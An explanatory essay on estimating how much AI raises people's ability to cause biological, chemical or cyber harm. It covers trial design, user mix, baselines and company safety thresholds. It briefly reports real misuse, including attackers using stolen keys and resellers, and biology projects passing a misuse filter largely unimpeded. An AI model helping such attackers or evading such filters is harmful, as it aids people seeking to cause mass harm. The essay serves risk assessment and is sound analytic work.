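# Estimating how much AI raises the ability to cause harm when the mix of users is unknown or changing

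## What does uplift measure, and why does it depend on the users?

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task, relative to a stated baseline. Suppose 10% of people complete a task using internet search alone, and 25% complete it using search plus an AI model. The uplift is 15 percentage points.

The term "uplift" comes up most often in debates about misuse, where people worry that a language model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network when they could not have done so otherwise. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define "harmful capability uplift" as the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) beyond what conventional tools already provide. They note that AI developers have written versions of this idea into their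 safety commitments. OpenAI, for instance, committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. Measuring "counterfactual" assistance requires comparing what those novices can do with the model to what they could have done without it.

Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial, which gives a randomly chosen group of participants access to the AI. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, of which 15 were randomised trials and seven dealt in some way with misuse by an attacker. The median study had 110 participants, and the range was from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000.

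Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) ties it to bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the change from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no humans. The same guidelines avoid the word because it presupposes that AI helps. That objection is fair, but the measured value can be zero or negative, and Paskov and colleagues cite a trial with software developers to show that AI access does not always raise performance.

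Uplift also differs from a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. A benchmark grades the model's output without involving users, so a high score does not imply that users will do better at real tasks. Users still have to ask for the right thing, notice when the answer is wrong and do whatever work the model cannot do for them. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing people alone with ordinary tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Comparing people with the model to people alone gives the uplift. The model-alone result shows whether the participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output.

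### Two outcomes for each person, one of them never seen

A participant either succeeds at a task (score 1) or fails (score 0). Y(1) is the score she would get with AI, and Y(0) is the score she would get without it. Her personal uplift, Y(1) − Y(0), is 1 if AI turns her failure into success, 0 if it makes no difference, and −1 if it turns her success into failure.

Nobody can observe both outcomes. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) uses Paul Holland's name for this, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Having her do the task twice, once with the AI and once without, measures the effect only under strong assumptions. According to the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), the first attempt must not affect the second, and neither her unaided performance nor the effect of the AI may change between attempts. The first assumption will often fail because people learn from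 attempting a task.

Random assignment avoids the problem by estimating the average uplift across a group instead of each person's uplift. If a coin flip decides who gets the AI, the two groups differ only by chance, apart from their access to it. The AI group's success rate therefore estimates how everyone in the trial would have done with the AI, and the control group's rate estimates how everyone would have done without it. Subtracting the second rate from the first estimates the average uplift for the people tested, because the difference between two averages equals the average of the individual differences. This requires that the control group doesn't use the AI and that everyone in the other group gets the same AI.

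A treatment can have no average effect and still change the outcome for many individuals. *Causal Inference* describes an imaginary population of 20 Greek gods and goddesses in which ten would die if everyone had a heart transplant and ten would die if no one did. The transplant would still kill six of them and save six others. It raises the risk of death by 20 percentage points among the goddesses and lowers it by 20 among the gods, and these effects cancel only because the population is evenly split. Similarly, an uplift trial could find no average effect even though one kind of user gains a lot and another does worse.

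### The average is a sum over kinds of user

Any average uplift in points can be written as a sum over groups:

U = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₖuₖ

Here s₁ is the first group's share of the population, u₁ is that group's average uplift in points, and so on through all k groups. The shares, which add up to 1, are the population's mix. Groups are worth separating when they differ in some effect modifier, a trait that changes how much a person gains from AI. Laboratory experience is an obvious candidate, as is AI literacy, the skill of getting useful work out of an AI system and spotting its errors.

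*Causal Inference* notes that a treatment generally has no single average effect, only an average effect "in a population with a particular mix of causal effect modifiers". Two populations matter for uplift. The reference population is the people tested in a trial, and researchers know its mix because they can count the participants. The target population is the people a decision-maker wants to know about, such as would-be attackers, and its mix is usually unknown.

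An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a trial has measured success rates for beginners and for trained people. Suppose also, generously, that these rates are exactly right and hold for the target population.

| Population (all figures invented) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners only | 2% | 8% | 6 | 4.0 |
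| Trained people only | 40% | 55% | 15 | 1.4 |
| 90% beginners, 10% trained | 5.8% | 12.7% | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 10% beginners, 90% trained | 36.2% | 50.3% | 14.1 | 1.4 |

With 90% beginners, the average uplift is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 15 = 6.9 points. With 10% beginners, it is 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.1 points. The model, the task, and how well each beginner and each trained person does are the same in both populations. If b is the share of beginners, the average uplift is 15 − 9b points, which ranges from 6 to 15.

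A bigger trial would not narrow that range. It would make the estimates of the four success rates more precise, but the example already treats those rates as exact. The range comes from not knowing b, which is a fact about people outside the trial. With a credible value for b, an analyst could reweight the trial's results to fit the target population. Even then, the results for each group might not apply to that population, because its beginners may differ from those in the trial in ways that nobody measured.

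### Points and ratios can move in opposite directions

The last two columns of the table move in opposite directions as the population shifts from mostly beginners to mostly trained people. Uplift in points doubles, from 6.9 to 14.1, while the uplift ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) falls from 2.2 to 1.4. AI therefore appears to matter more in the trained population if uplift is measured in points, but less if it is measured as a ratio.

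Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The percentage-point increase measures additional successes. If 1,000 people attempt the task, AI adds 69 successes in the beginner-heavy population and 141 in the other. The ratio measures how many times more common success becomes, and it depends heavily on the initial success rate. Trained people who already succeed 40% of the time cannot have a ratio above 2.5, even if AI makes them succeed every time, while beginners who start at 2% could in principle reach 50.

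*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example of the same split in real data. A treatment for high blood pressure cut the five-year risk of stroke to 0.6 times its previous level in both mild-risk and moderate-risk patients, so its effect was the same on the ratio scale. But the risk fell by 0.6 percentage points in the mild-risk group and by 8 percentage points in the moderate-risk group. Whether a trait counts as an effect modifier can therefore depend on the measure.

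Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it is easy to read, with 1 meaning no gain, and has no units, so it can be compared across tasks with different scoring systems. When people without AI never succeed, the ratio becomes infinite, and they propose treating that as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This proposal has some merit, because a difference of a few percentage points may understate the importance of going from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding. But in a small trial, the ratio can easily become infinite by chance. In a hypothetical control group of 20 people who each have a 5% chance of success, nobody succeeds about 36% of the time, and a single success in the AI group then makes the ratio infinite. Very low rates can also make the ratio misleading in large populations. In an example from *Causal Inference*, a risk that rises from 1 in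 a million to 3 in a million triples but increases by only 0.0002 percentage points.

Another drawback of the ratio when the mix is in doubt is that it can't be averaged across groups using their population shares. For the beginner-heavy population, that method gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1.375, or about 3.7, but the true ratio is 2.2. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) makes the general point that a ratio needs different, more complicated weights. The right weight for each group is its share of the successes that would happen without AI. Beginners make up 90% of this population but only 31% of its unaided successes, so their fourfold gain gets a weight of only 0.31.

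A study that publishes only group ratios therefore omits information its readers need. *Causal Inference* recommends reporting both underlying rates for every group. This seems clearly right for uplift, because readers can use the rates to compute either measure for any mix of users.

### From uplift to risk

The 69 and 141 extra successes are not yet amounts of harm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats an AI system's capabilities as neutral and places the risk in the intentions and actions of its users. On that view, a study should first state a risk model, which describes who might do what and with which resources, and then use it to define success. If the concern is a lone, low-skilled person with little money, success might mean finishing the task with limited supplies and no new equipment. A study in a well-stocked laboratory would miss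 that result.

Estimating risk from uplift requires at least the number of people who would try and the damage a success would do. Either can change which group accounts for more of the added risk. With the invented rates above, AI adds 60 successes among 1,000 beginners who make an attempt and 1.5 among ten trained people, although the trained people's uplift per person is more than twice as large. If each trained person's success did a hundred times the damage, the trained group would account for more of the added harm. AI might also change how many people try, which can't be measured in a trial where every participant is assigned the task.

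### What a trial leaves open

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for a properly limited claim. The claim must name, among other things, the population, the task, what the researchers compared AI access with, and the period of the study. Researchers who run a careful trial can fill in all of these for their own study. Someone deciding whether to release a model has to fill them in for people who were never in the trial, and for those people each one is unknown.

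Uplift depends partly on who the users are. Malicious actors do not sign up for studies, so researchers recruit students, professionals or domain experts instead. Paskov and colleagues stress that these stand-ins differ systematically from real adversaries in their motives, incentives and constraints. Cost also limits whom researchers can recruit, even in studies unrelated to misuse. One of their interviewees wanted to study AI in legal work but tested law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

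Uplift also depends on what those users would do without the AI, because it is the difference between their results with and without it. Some studies allow the comparison group only basic internet search, while others provide human experts or alternative software. Suppose that the beginners in the invented example could reach 5% with an older, freely available model. Their uplift from the new model then drops from 6 points to 3, though the new model is no less capable. Researchers distinguish the control condition inside one study from the baseline used to compare results across studies or over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that control participants may use commercial AI tools after hours, which is much easier than it would be for control participants in a drug trial to get the experimental drug.

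Finally, both the users and their alternatives change. If half the beginners in the 90% population acquire training, average uplift rises from 6.9 to about 11 points with no change in the model. Uplift within each group can also change. An interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a person who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another interviewee complained that people confuse how well users can use an AI system today with how well they would use it a few years after its release, once they have had time to improve. A trial measures how well people use the system today, while decisions about releasing a model often depend on how well they would use it later.

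## Which users should the estimate describe, and how much should each count?

AI companies know a lot about their customers, but almost none of those customers would ever attempt an attack. An average over all customers mostly describes people doing ordinary work. The target population is would-be attackers, who may differ from the average customer in skill, patience or money.

Suppose that 50 of a model's 10 million users would attempt an attack. If the model raised their chance of success from 0% to 100%, the average uplift across all users would be only 0.0005 percentage points. Customer records can also miss attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who worked with stolen access keys, and scientists who used resellers to reach the company's models from regions where it offers no service.

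Researchers can't sample attackers directly, because attackers don't volunteer for studies and are too rare to turn up by chance. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumed that about 0.03 in every million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering would try to make a virus in a given year. At that rate, a random sample of a million such graduates would probably contain none. Researchers also can't count would-be attackers from public records, because these people hide their intentions, and some would decide to attack only once an attack looked feasible.

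### Whom the safety frameworks name

AI companies have responded by specifying a kind of user in advance. Their safety frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, compared six member companies' frameworks in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). It found that each company asked, in slightly different words, whether a model would significantly help people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. The wording below dates from May 2025.

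| Organisation | Users named in the main threshold | Users named in a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | "individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise" | No consensus |
| Anthropic | "individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" | "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)" |
| OpenAI | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "an expert" developing a highly dangerous new threat |
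| Google DeepMind | "a low-resourced actor" | None listed |

These descriptions cover different people. OpenAI used the word "novice" for its main group, but that group had a basic technical background, which rules out most of the public. Google DeepMind described its group by resources, so it could include a poorly funded virologist. Anthropic's hypothetical attacker had no specialised expertise at the start but did have funding and up to a year to work. The choice of description also greatly changes the size of the group. Righetti's model has about 20 million people with science or engineering bachelor's degrees, and another 200 million in a catch-all group.

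The Forum reported full agreement only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled users, though several companies also had thresholds for experts. Microsoft put uplift for both groups on one scale. It rated a model as medium risk if it gave "some assistance" to a PhD-level expert making a known threat. It rated a model as critical if it gave an expert meaningful help with a highly dangerous new threat or significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person making a known one.

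In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so their safeguards had mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. It launched one of them, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, and in explaining that decision cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes.

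A threshold specifies the kind of user and, loosely, how much help is too much; the Forum concedes that nobody has defined "significant" uplift. The threshold doesn't specify how many such users there are, how often they would try to cause harm, or how much damage they would do.

### From shares of people to shares of harm

Take a group of N people who each make a attempts per year. Without AI, a fraction p₀ of attempts succeed, and each success does an amount of harm H. The group therefore causes N × a × p₀ × H of harm per year. If AI raises the success rate to p₁ and changes nothing else, the added harm is:

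added harm = N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × H

The term in brackets is the group's uplift in points, and adding up the results for all groups gives the total. A risk estimate has to weight each group's uplift by N × a × H, the group's number of attempts multiplied by the damage a successful attempt would do, rather than by its share of people, as an ordinary average does.

These weights can differ greatly from population shares. In the invented example below, one in ten novices makes an attempt each year, every trained person makes one, and all successes do equal harm.

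| Group (all figures invented) | People | Attempts per person per year | Total attempts | Uplift per attempt | Added successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.1 points | 1 |
| Trained people | 100 | 1 | 100 | 5 points | 5 |
| Trained people's share | 1% | | 9% | | 83% |

Uplift is about 0.15 percentage points when averaged over people. Applying that average to the 1,100 attempts would predict 1.6 added successes, but the true number is 6. Averaging over attempts instead gives an uplift of 0.55 points, which predicts the correct number.

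The result depends heavily on how often novices try. If each novice made ten attempts a year, novices would add 100 successes and the trained people's share would fall from 83% to 5%. The two groups would contribute equally if novices averaged one attempt every two years. Even if a trial measured both uplift figures perfectly, we would still need attempt rates to determine which group matters more.

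Multiplying a group's average number of attempts by its average uplift gives the right number of added successes per person only if attempts and uplift are unrelated within the group. Suppose a group has 1,000 people. Half make two attempts a year, and AI raises their chance of success on each by 4 percentage points. The other half never try and would gain nothing. The averages are one attempt and 2 percentage points, which implies 20 added successes a year. The real number is 40, because the people who gain are the ones who try. Persistent attackers might well be better than others at getting useful work out of an AI system. If so, an estimate based on group averages would be too low.

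### Estimating the terms that trials can't measure

AI can also change the number of attackers, how often they try and how much damage they do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to estimate all of these, developed at the risk-management organisation SaferAI. It has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
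2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success, and the damage from each success.
3. Estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI, which gives the baseline risk.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what an AI model can do, such as its score on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if a model reached a given score.
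6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

In step 5, each expert gives a most likely value and a range. The experts then discuss their disagreements and estimate again. In step 6, a computer draws one value for each factor from these ranges, multiplies the values together and records the result. Many repetitions give a distribution of possible yearly harm, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance of damage above a billion dollars" (an invented figure). The distribution reflects the experts' uncertainty, but the simulation adds no evidence beyond their estimates.

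Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. They distinguish three kinds of uplift: efficacy uplift raises the probability that an attack succeeds, volume uplift raises the number of attacks, and target uplift lets attackers go after larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. A trial that assigns a fixed task measures only efficacy uplift. The three effects multiply, so if AI raised the success rate, the number of attacks and the damage per successful attack by 50% each (invented figures), expected harm would be about 3.4 times as large.

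The inputs to this work vary in quality. The benchmark scores are measurements, and the baselines draw on threat-intelligence data and past cases, with one expert reviewing each. But the estimates of how AI changes each factor are judgements. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied them for a single scenario. For the other scenarios, the team experimented with language models playing the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

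The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities of success, partly because only probabilities are capped at 1. Even so, the weights were more uncertain than the uplift per attempt. The simulated experts' answers were similar to the humans' on probabilities but often much lower on quantities.

In seven of the nine scenarios, modeled total risk was higher with the AI systems available at the time than without them. Across the models, AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. That seems right, although their companion paper on the method suggests that it can support overall claims about risk with high confidence.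 So far, the method is most useful for finding the source of disagreements. Two analysts whose estimates of total risk differ tenfold can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about what the AI does for each attacker.

Righetti's report, written at the research organisation GovAI, does something similar for the narrower threat of individuals or very small groups engineering a virus to cause an epidemic. His estimates by group are close to the weights required for the formula. The second value in each pair is his estimate for a hypothetical future in which an AI system can coach people in laboratory work and planning an attack.

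| Righetti's estimates, without → with such an AI system | Wet-lab biology PhDs | Science or engineering bachelor's degrees | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The 10-point gain for people with bachelor's degrees is an assumption that defines the scenario, not a trial result. The other figures are Righetti's judgement, based on past cases, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. With these inputs, he estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if nobody took further precautions. His 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02–1.4% before and 0.15–13% after. Six subject experts and five forecasters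 with strong track records reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower central estimates, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

The PhDs have the largest uplift, 20 points against 10 for people with bachelor's degrees. But the number of people able to engineer a virus rises from 89,000 to 981,000 in the model, and there are only 150,000 PhDs, so more than four-fifths of the newly capable people must come from the less-trained groups. The PhDs partly make up for their smaller numbers because each is five times as likely to try as someone with a bachelor's degree, even after Righetti doubles the latter's rate to allow for AI. The ranking depends heavily on that factor of five, and there is very little evidence for it.

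### What is known about real attackers

Past attacks give some evidence about who tries to cause harm, but they mostly involved crude weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes how al-Qaeda in Iraq built chlorine bombs in the 2000s. According to the CIA officer who led operations against the network, the blasts killed people but the chlorine did not. The Islamic State, which grew out of that group, later used similarly crude chlorine devices dozens of times. These attackers were motivated and tried repeatedly, but they lacked the skill to make the chemical part work. It is hard to say what would have made it work, or whether an AI system would have supplied it. The same problem arises in biology. The barriers to an attack are hard to identify, and, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering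 them.

AI companies have a newer source of evidence in that they can see some of what people do with their models. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In cybersecurity, the people involved ranged from suspected state-backed groups to lone individuals, and Anthropic concluded that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. A hacktivist, several financially motivated individuals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against multiple victims. In the company's view, these campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier. This is evidence that less-skilled attackers have gained a lot from AI, but it doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what these attackers would have managed without the model.

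The five biological cases, by contrast, all involve working scientists, some of them on state-supported projects, whose research could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic says it does not claim they meant harm. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, a New York Times article by Volz, calls the cases "potential plots", which shows how easily a count of suspicious activity can become a count of attackers. Anthropic describes the size of the benefit in only one case. A researcher planning work on avian influenza used two of Anthropic's weaker models, and the company judged that the help was limited and mainly clerical.

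We can't reliably infer the mix of attackers from these disclosures. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases and says that they "aren't typical misuse". The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search of state institutions will find professional scientists, so we can't use it to estimate how common they are compared with novices, whom the company would have had to look for elsewhere.

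Even an unselective search would catch some people more easily than others. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests often come from less sophisticated users, since skilled ones can make dangerous work look like routine research. Its automated filter for biology is meant mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and two of the five projects passed through it largely unimpeded. The number of cases a company finds in a group is roughly the true number multiplied by the chance of detecting each one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company finds 50 novices and 10 experts. If it detects half of the novices and 5% of the experts, the true numbers are 100 and 200, so experts are the larger group. No company has published the detection rates needed for this correction, and they would be difficult to estimate because a company doesn't know about the cases it misses.

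Accounts don't always correspond to individual people. One account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and in another case a single actor operated through 16 organisations. Someone who used another company's model, or ran a freely downloadable one at home, would not appear in Anthropic's account data.

### Many novices or a few experts?

There are many more novices than experts, but experts are more likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) examined this trade-off in *Who Should We Fear More*, before current AI systems existed. In their model, an attacker has to complete a chain of independent steps. The chance of completing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the attacker's power, and power follows a power law, so a few attackers have a great deal and most have little. The model implies that if an attack occurs, the perpetrator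 was probably powerful, even though weaker attackers are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker attackers quickly become the more likely source.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 novices each have a 20% chance of completing any one step of a task, that 100 experts each have an 80% chance, and that everyone tries the task once. If the task has six steps, a novice succeeds with probability 0.2⁶, so on average fewer than one novice succeeds, compared with 26 experts. If it has three steps, the expected numbers are 80 novices and 51 experts. Each additional step cuts a novice's chance of success by four-fifths but an expert's by only one-fifth. So it matters whether AI removes whole steps, such as by doing them itself, or only makes each step somewhat easier.

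Sandberg and Nelson's result concerns who is likely to be behind an attack. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know who would carry out the additional attacks, who may be different people. If AI raises novices' chance at each of the six steps from 20% to 35% and experts' from 80% to 85%, about 38 experts and 18 novices succeed. An expert is still the more likely perpetrator, but novices account for 61% of the additional successes. Someone who worries mostly about experts and someone who wants thresholds based on novices could both accept these numbers.

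Other disagreements are about the facts. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argued that biological weapons are so unwieldy and imprecise that states remained unlikely to use them on a large scale in the near term, while lone individuals, terrorists and apocalyptic groups had a record of trying. Writing in TIME, Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, the co-author of the risk-chain paper, complain that the field is too focused on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and leaves threats from states and organised groups "dangerously under-examined". In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, almauroni welcomes their article as a change from the usual warnings about home-made pandemics. Righetti's report deals with the scenario that Hersman and Nelson think gets too much attention, although he says that state programmes and other weapons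 need separate analysis.

Some harm might come from an accident rather than an attack. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026), Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID, says he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate programme. The formula can cover this if "attempts" means dangerous experiments and "success" means an escape. Professional scientists would then get most of the weight, because they perform those experiments, and a threshold that considers only novices would miss the risk.

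The case for focusing on novices is strongest where AI does whole steps for the user and many people would try if they thought they could succeed, while the case for experts is strongest where an attack still requires a lot of practical work or the danger comes from state programmes. These conditions may differ between weapons, so it makes little sense to choose one group for all purposes. An estimate should give novices, trained individuals and state teams separate rows, with the assumed number of people, attempts, uplift and harm for each, and should report how much those assumptions would have to change to alter the ranking. In the invented example with 10,000 novices and 100 trained people, the trained group becomes the greater concern if novices make fewer than one attempt each every two years.

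## What should people with AI be compared with?

Each row of such an estimate needs an uplift figure, which depends on what people with AI are compared with. Researchers set the control condition before a trial starts, and this condition often differs from the baseline needed for a later decision, such as the tools available in a given year or the models already on the market.

Suppose 5% of a control group succeed at a task using the internet without AI, and 17% of another group succeed with a new model. The uplift is 12 percentage points. A company that already sells an older model may want to know how much more the new one helps. If 14% of people would succeed with the older model, the answer is 3 points, but the company can't learn this from the trial because nobody in it used the older model.

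The company could take the older model's uplift from an earlier trial, say 9 points, and subtract it from 12. That works only if both trials tested the same kind of people on the same task and gave their control groups the same tools. The subtraction also combines the chance errors of both trials. If each uplift has a standard error of 4 points, their difference has a standard error of about 5.7 points, almost twice the 3-point difference the company wants to measure.

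A third group using the older model would make the comparison fair, but the trial would have to be very large. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 17%, and about 2,300 per group for the same chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 17%. The typical study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews was far smaller. A trial of ordinary size will therefore usually miss a real uplift over the older model, so a result of "no significant uplift" is very weak evidence of safety.

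### The question behind each comparison

In the invented example below, 5% of people succeed with pre-AI tools, and five successive models raise the success rate to 8%, 11%, 14%, 17% and 20%. Model 1 has open weights, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. One company made models 2 and 4, and a rival made models 3 and 5. Model 4 has just come out.

| What the comparison group has | Its success rate (invented) | Uplift from model 4, in points | Question answered |
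|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 16 | What does the model add to what people already know? |
| Internet without AI | 5% | 12 | What does it add to ordinary online research? |
| Tools of a fixed year before model 1 | 5% | 12 | How much has changed since that year? |
| Best open-weight model (model 1) | 8% | 9 | What does it add to AI that nobody can withdraw? |
| Developer's previous model (model 2) | 11% | 6 | What does this company's upgrade add? |
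| Best rival model (model 3) | 14% | 3 | What does it add to everything already on offer? |
| A human expert's help | 30% | −13 | Could it replace an expert whom an attacker would have to recruit? |

None of these numbers is the "real" uplift of model 4. The no-tools comparison has little bearing on misuse, because nearly every attacker can search the internet. Internet search is the usual comparison. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on whether AI models pose risks beyond those society is used to from earlier technologies, such as search engines.

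A fixed-year baseline may include some AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons whose baseline is what a team could do "with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". This is a pre-AI baseline only in the loose sense that it excludes later models.

Anthropic's threshold also compares a model with human help. It depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This compares two kinds of help for the same people, which differs from testing the model against an expert. A model that is worse than the specialist, like model 4 in the table, can still matter a great deal, because few attackers could recruit such a person, while a model might help thousands of people at once.

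### How small steps add up

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, group baselines into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by allowing only 2023-level technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies did not consistently specify which type they used.

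The choice matters more with every release:

| Model (all figures invented) | Success rate | Uplift over pre-AI tools | Uplift over the model before | Ratio to the model before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3 points | 3 points | 1.60 |
| 2 | 11% | 6 points | 3 points | 1.38 |
| 3 | 14% | 9 points | 3 points | 1.27 |
| 4 | 17% | 12 points | 3 points | 1.21 |
| 5 | 20% | 15 points | 3 points | 1.18 |

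Model 1 has no earlier model, so its baseline is the pre-AI tools. Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards once uplift reaches 5 points. Model 2 triggers the rule with a pre-AI baseline, but no model ever does with a post-AI baseline, although attackers eventually succeed four times as often as they did at the start. If uplift is measured as a ratio, each release also looks less important than the last.

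If each model is compared only with the previous one, small increases in risk can add up without any single release exceeding the limit. Critics call this the "boiling frog" problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also recognizes the problem, which its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls "risk creep". A developer can also split a 6-point advance into two releases to stay under a 5-point limit without slowing down.

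Limits set as ratios are even worse because the increases compound. If a rule allowed each release to raise the success rate by a quarter of the previous release's rate, five releases would take it from 5% to about 15%, and ten would take it to about 47%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms.

A moving baseline loses no information if someone measures every step and adds them together; the five steps of 3 points still add up to 15. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers use different baselines, with none in common, so their published steps can't simply be added. The steps are also hard to detect, as the sample sizes above show. If all five trials report "no significant uplift", a reader who adds up the results will get zero instead of 15 points.

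### The internet is no longer free of AI

An internet-only control group used to show reasonably well how people worked without a chatbot. But search engines now put AI-written answers above their ordinary links, so people who only search the web are also using AI, even if none of them secretly opens a chatbot.

Researchers can block these answers, which keeps the control condition close to the one in older trials, but participants then work with a kind of internet that few people still use. If researchers allow the answers, the control condition is realistic, but the control group gets some help from AI. If that help raised the group's success rate from 5% to 9%, the uplift from model 4 would fall from 12 points to 8 (invented figures). A reader who compared this trial with an older one might wrongly conclude that AI models had become less dangerous, when the uplift was lower because the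 control group had also used AI.

Blocking AI answers doesn't fully recreate the pre-AI internet either. Some web pages now contain AI-written text, and participants may have learned things from a chatbot months before the trial, so a pre-AI control group gets harder to assemble each year. Researchers who want a pre-AI baseline should preserve the tasks and detailed control results from early trials, although the participants in those trials may differ from new ones in other ways.

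Two control groups, one with AI answers in its search results and one without, would be better than either alone. If a trial has only one control group, researchers should report which kind of search that group had, because "internet access" can now mean either.

### What the companies' frameworks use

Companies often discuss baselines in terms of marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk under some baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, looked at the safety frameworks of 13 organisations as of October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The table gives those six companies' relevant wording, with Anthropic's updated to July 2026.

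| Company and date of text | Comparison | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "the best AI models as of 2023" | Whether a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | Whether OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "other publicly available models that have weaker security" | How much security the model needs |
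| Meta, February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" | Whether a model crosses the critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | How Microsoft rates the model's capability |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools, "such as internet search" | Whether a model crosses a threshold |

The last column matters because a company can use one baseline to decide how dangerous a model is and another to decide how much protection it needs. In 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic judged models against a fixed 2023 baseline before taking safeguards into account, but its policy also let it reconsider the safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Asking only which baseline a company uses can therefore be misleading.

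Some of the wording is too loose to define a baseline. Amazon's "existing tools" might or might not include other AI models. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, but it doesn't specify a year or a set of tools for comparison.

OpenAI's wording may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

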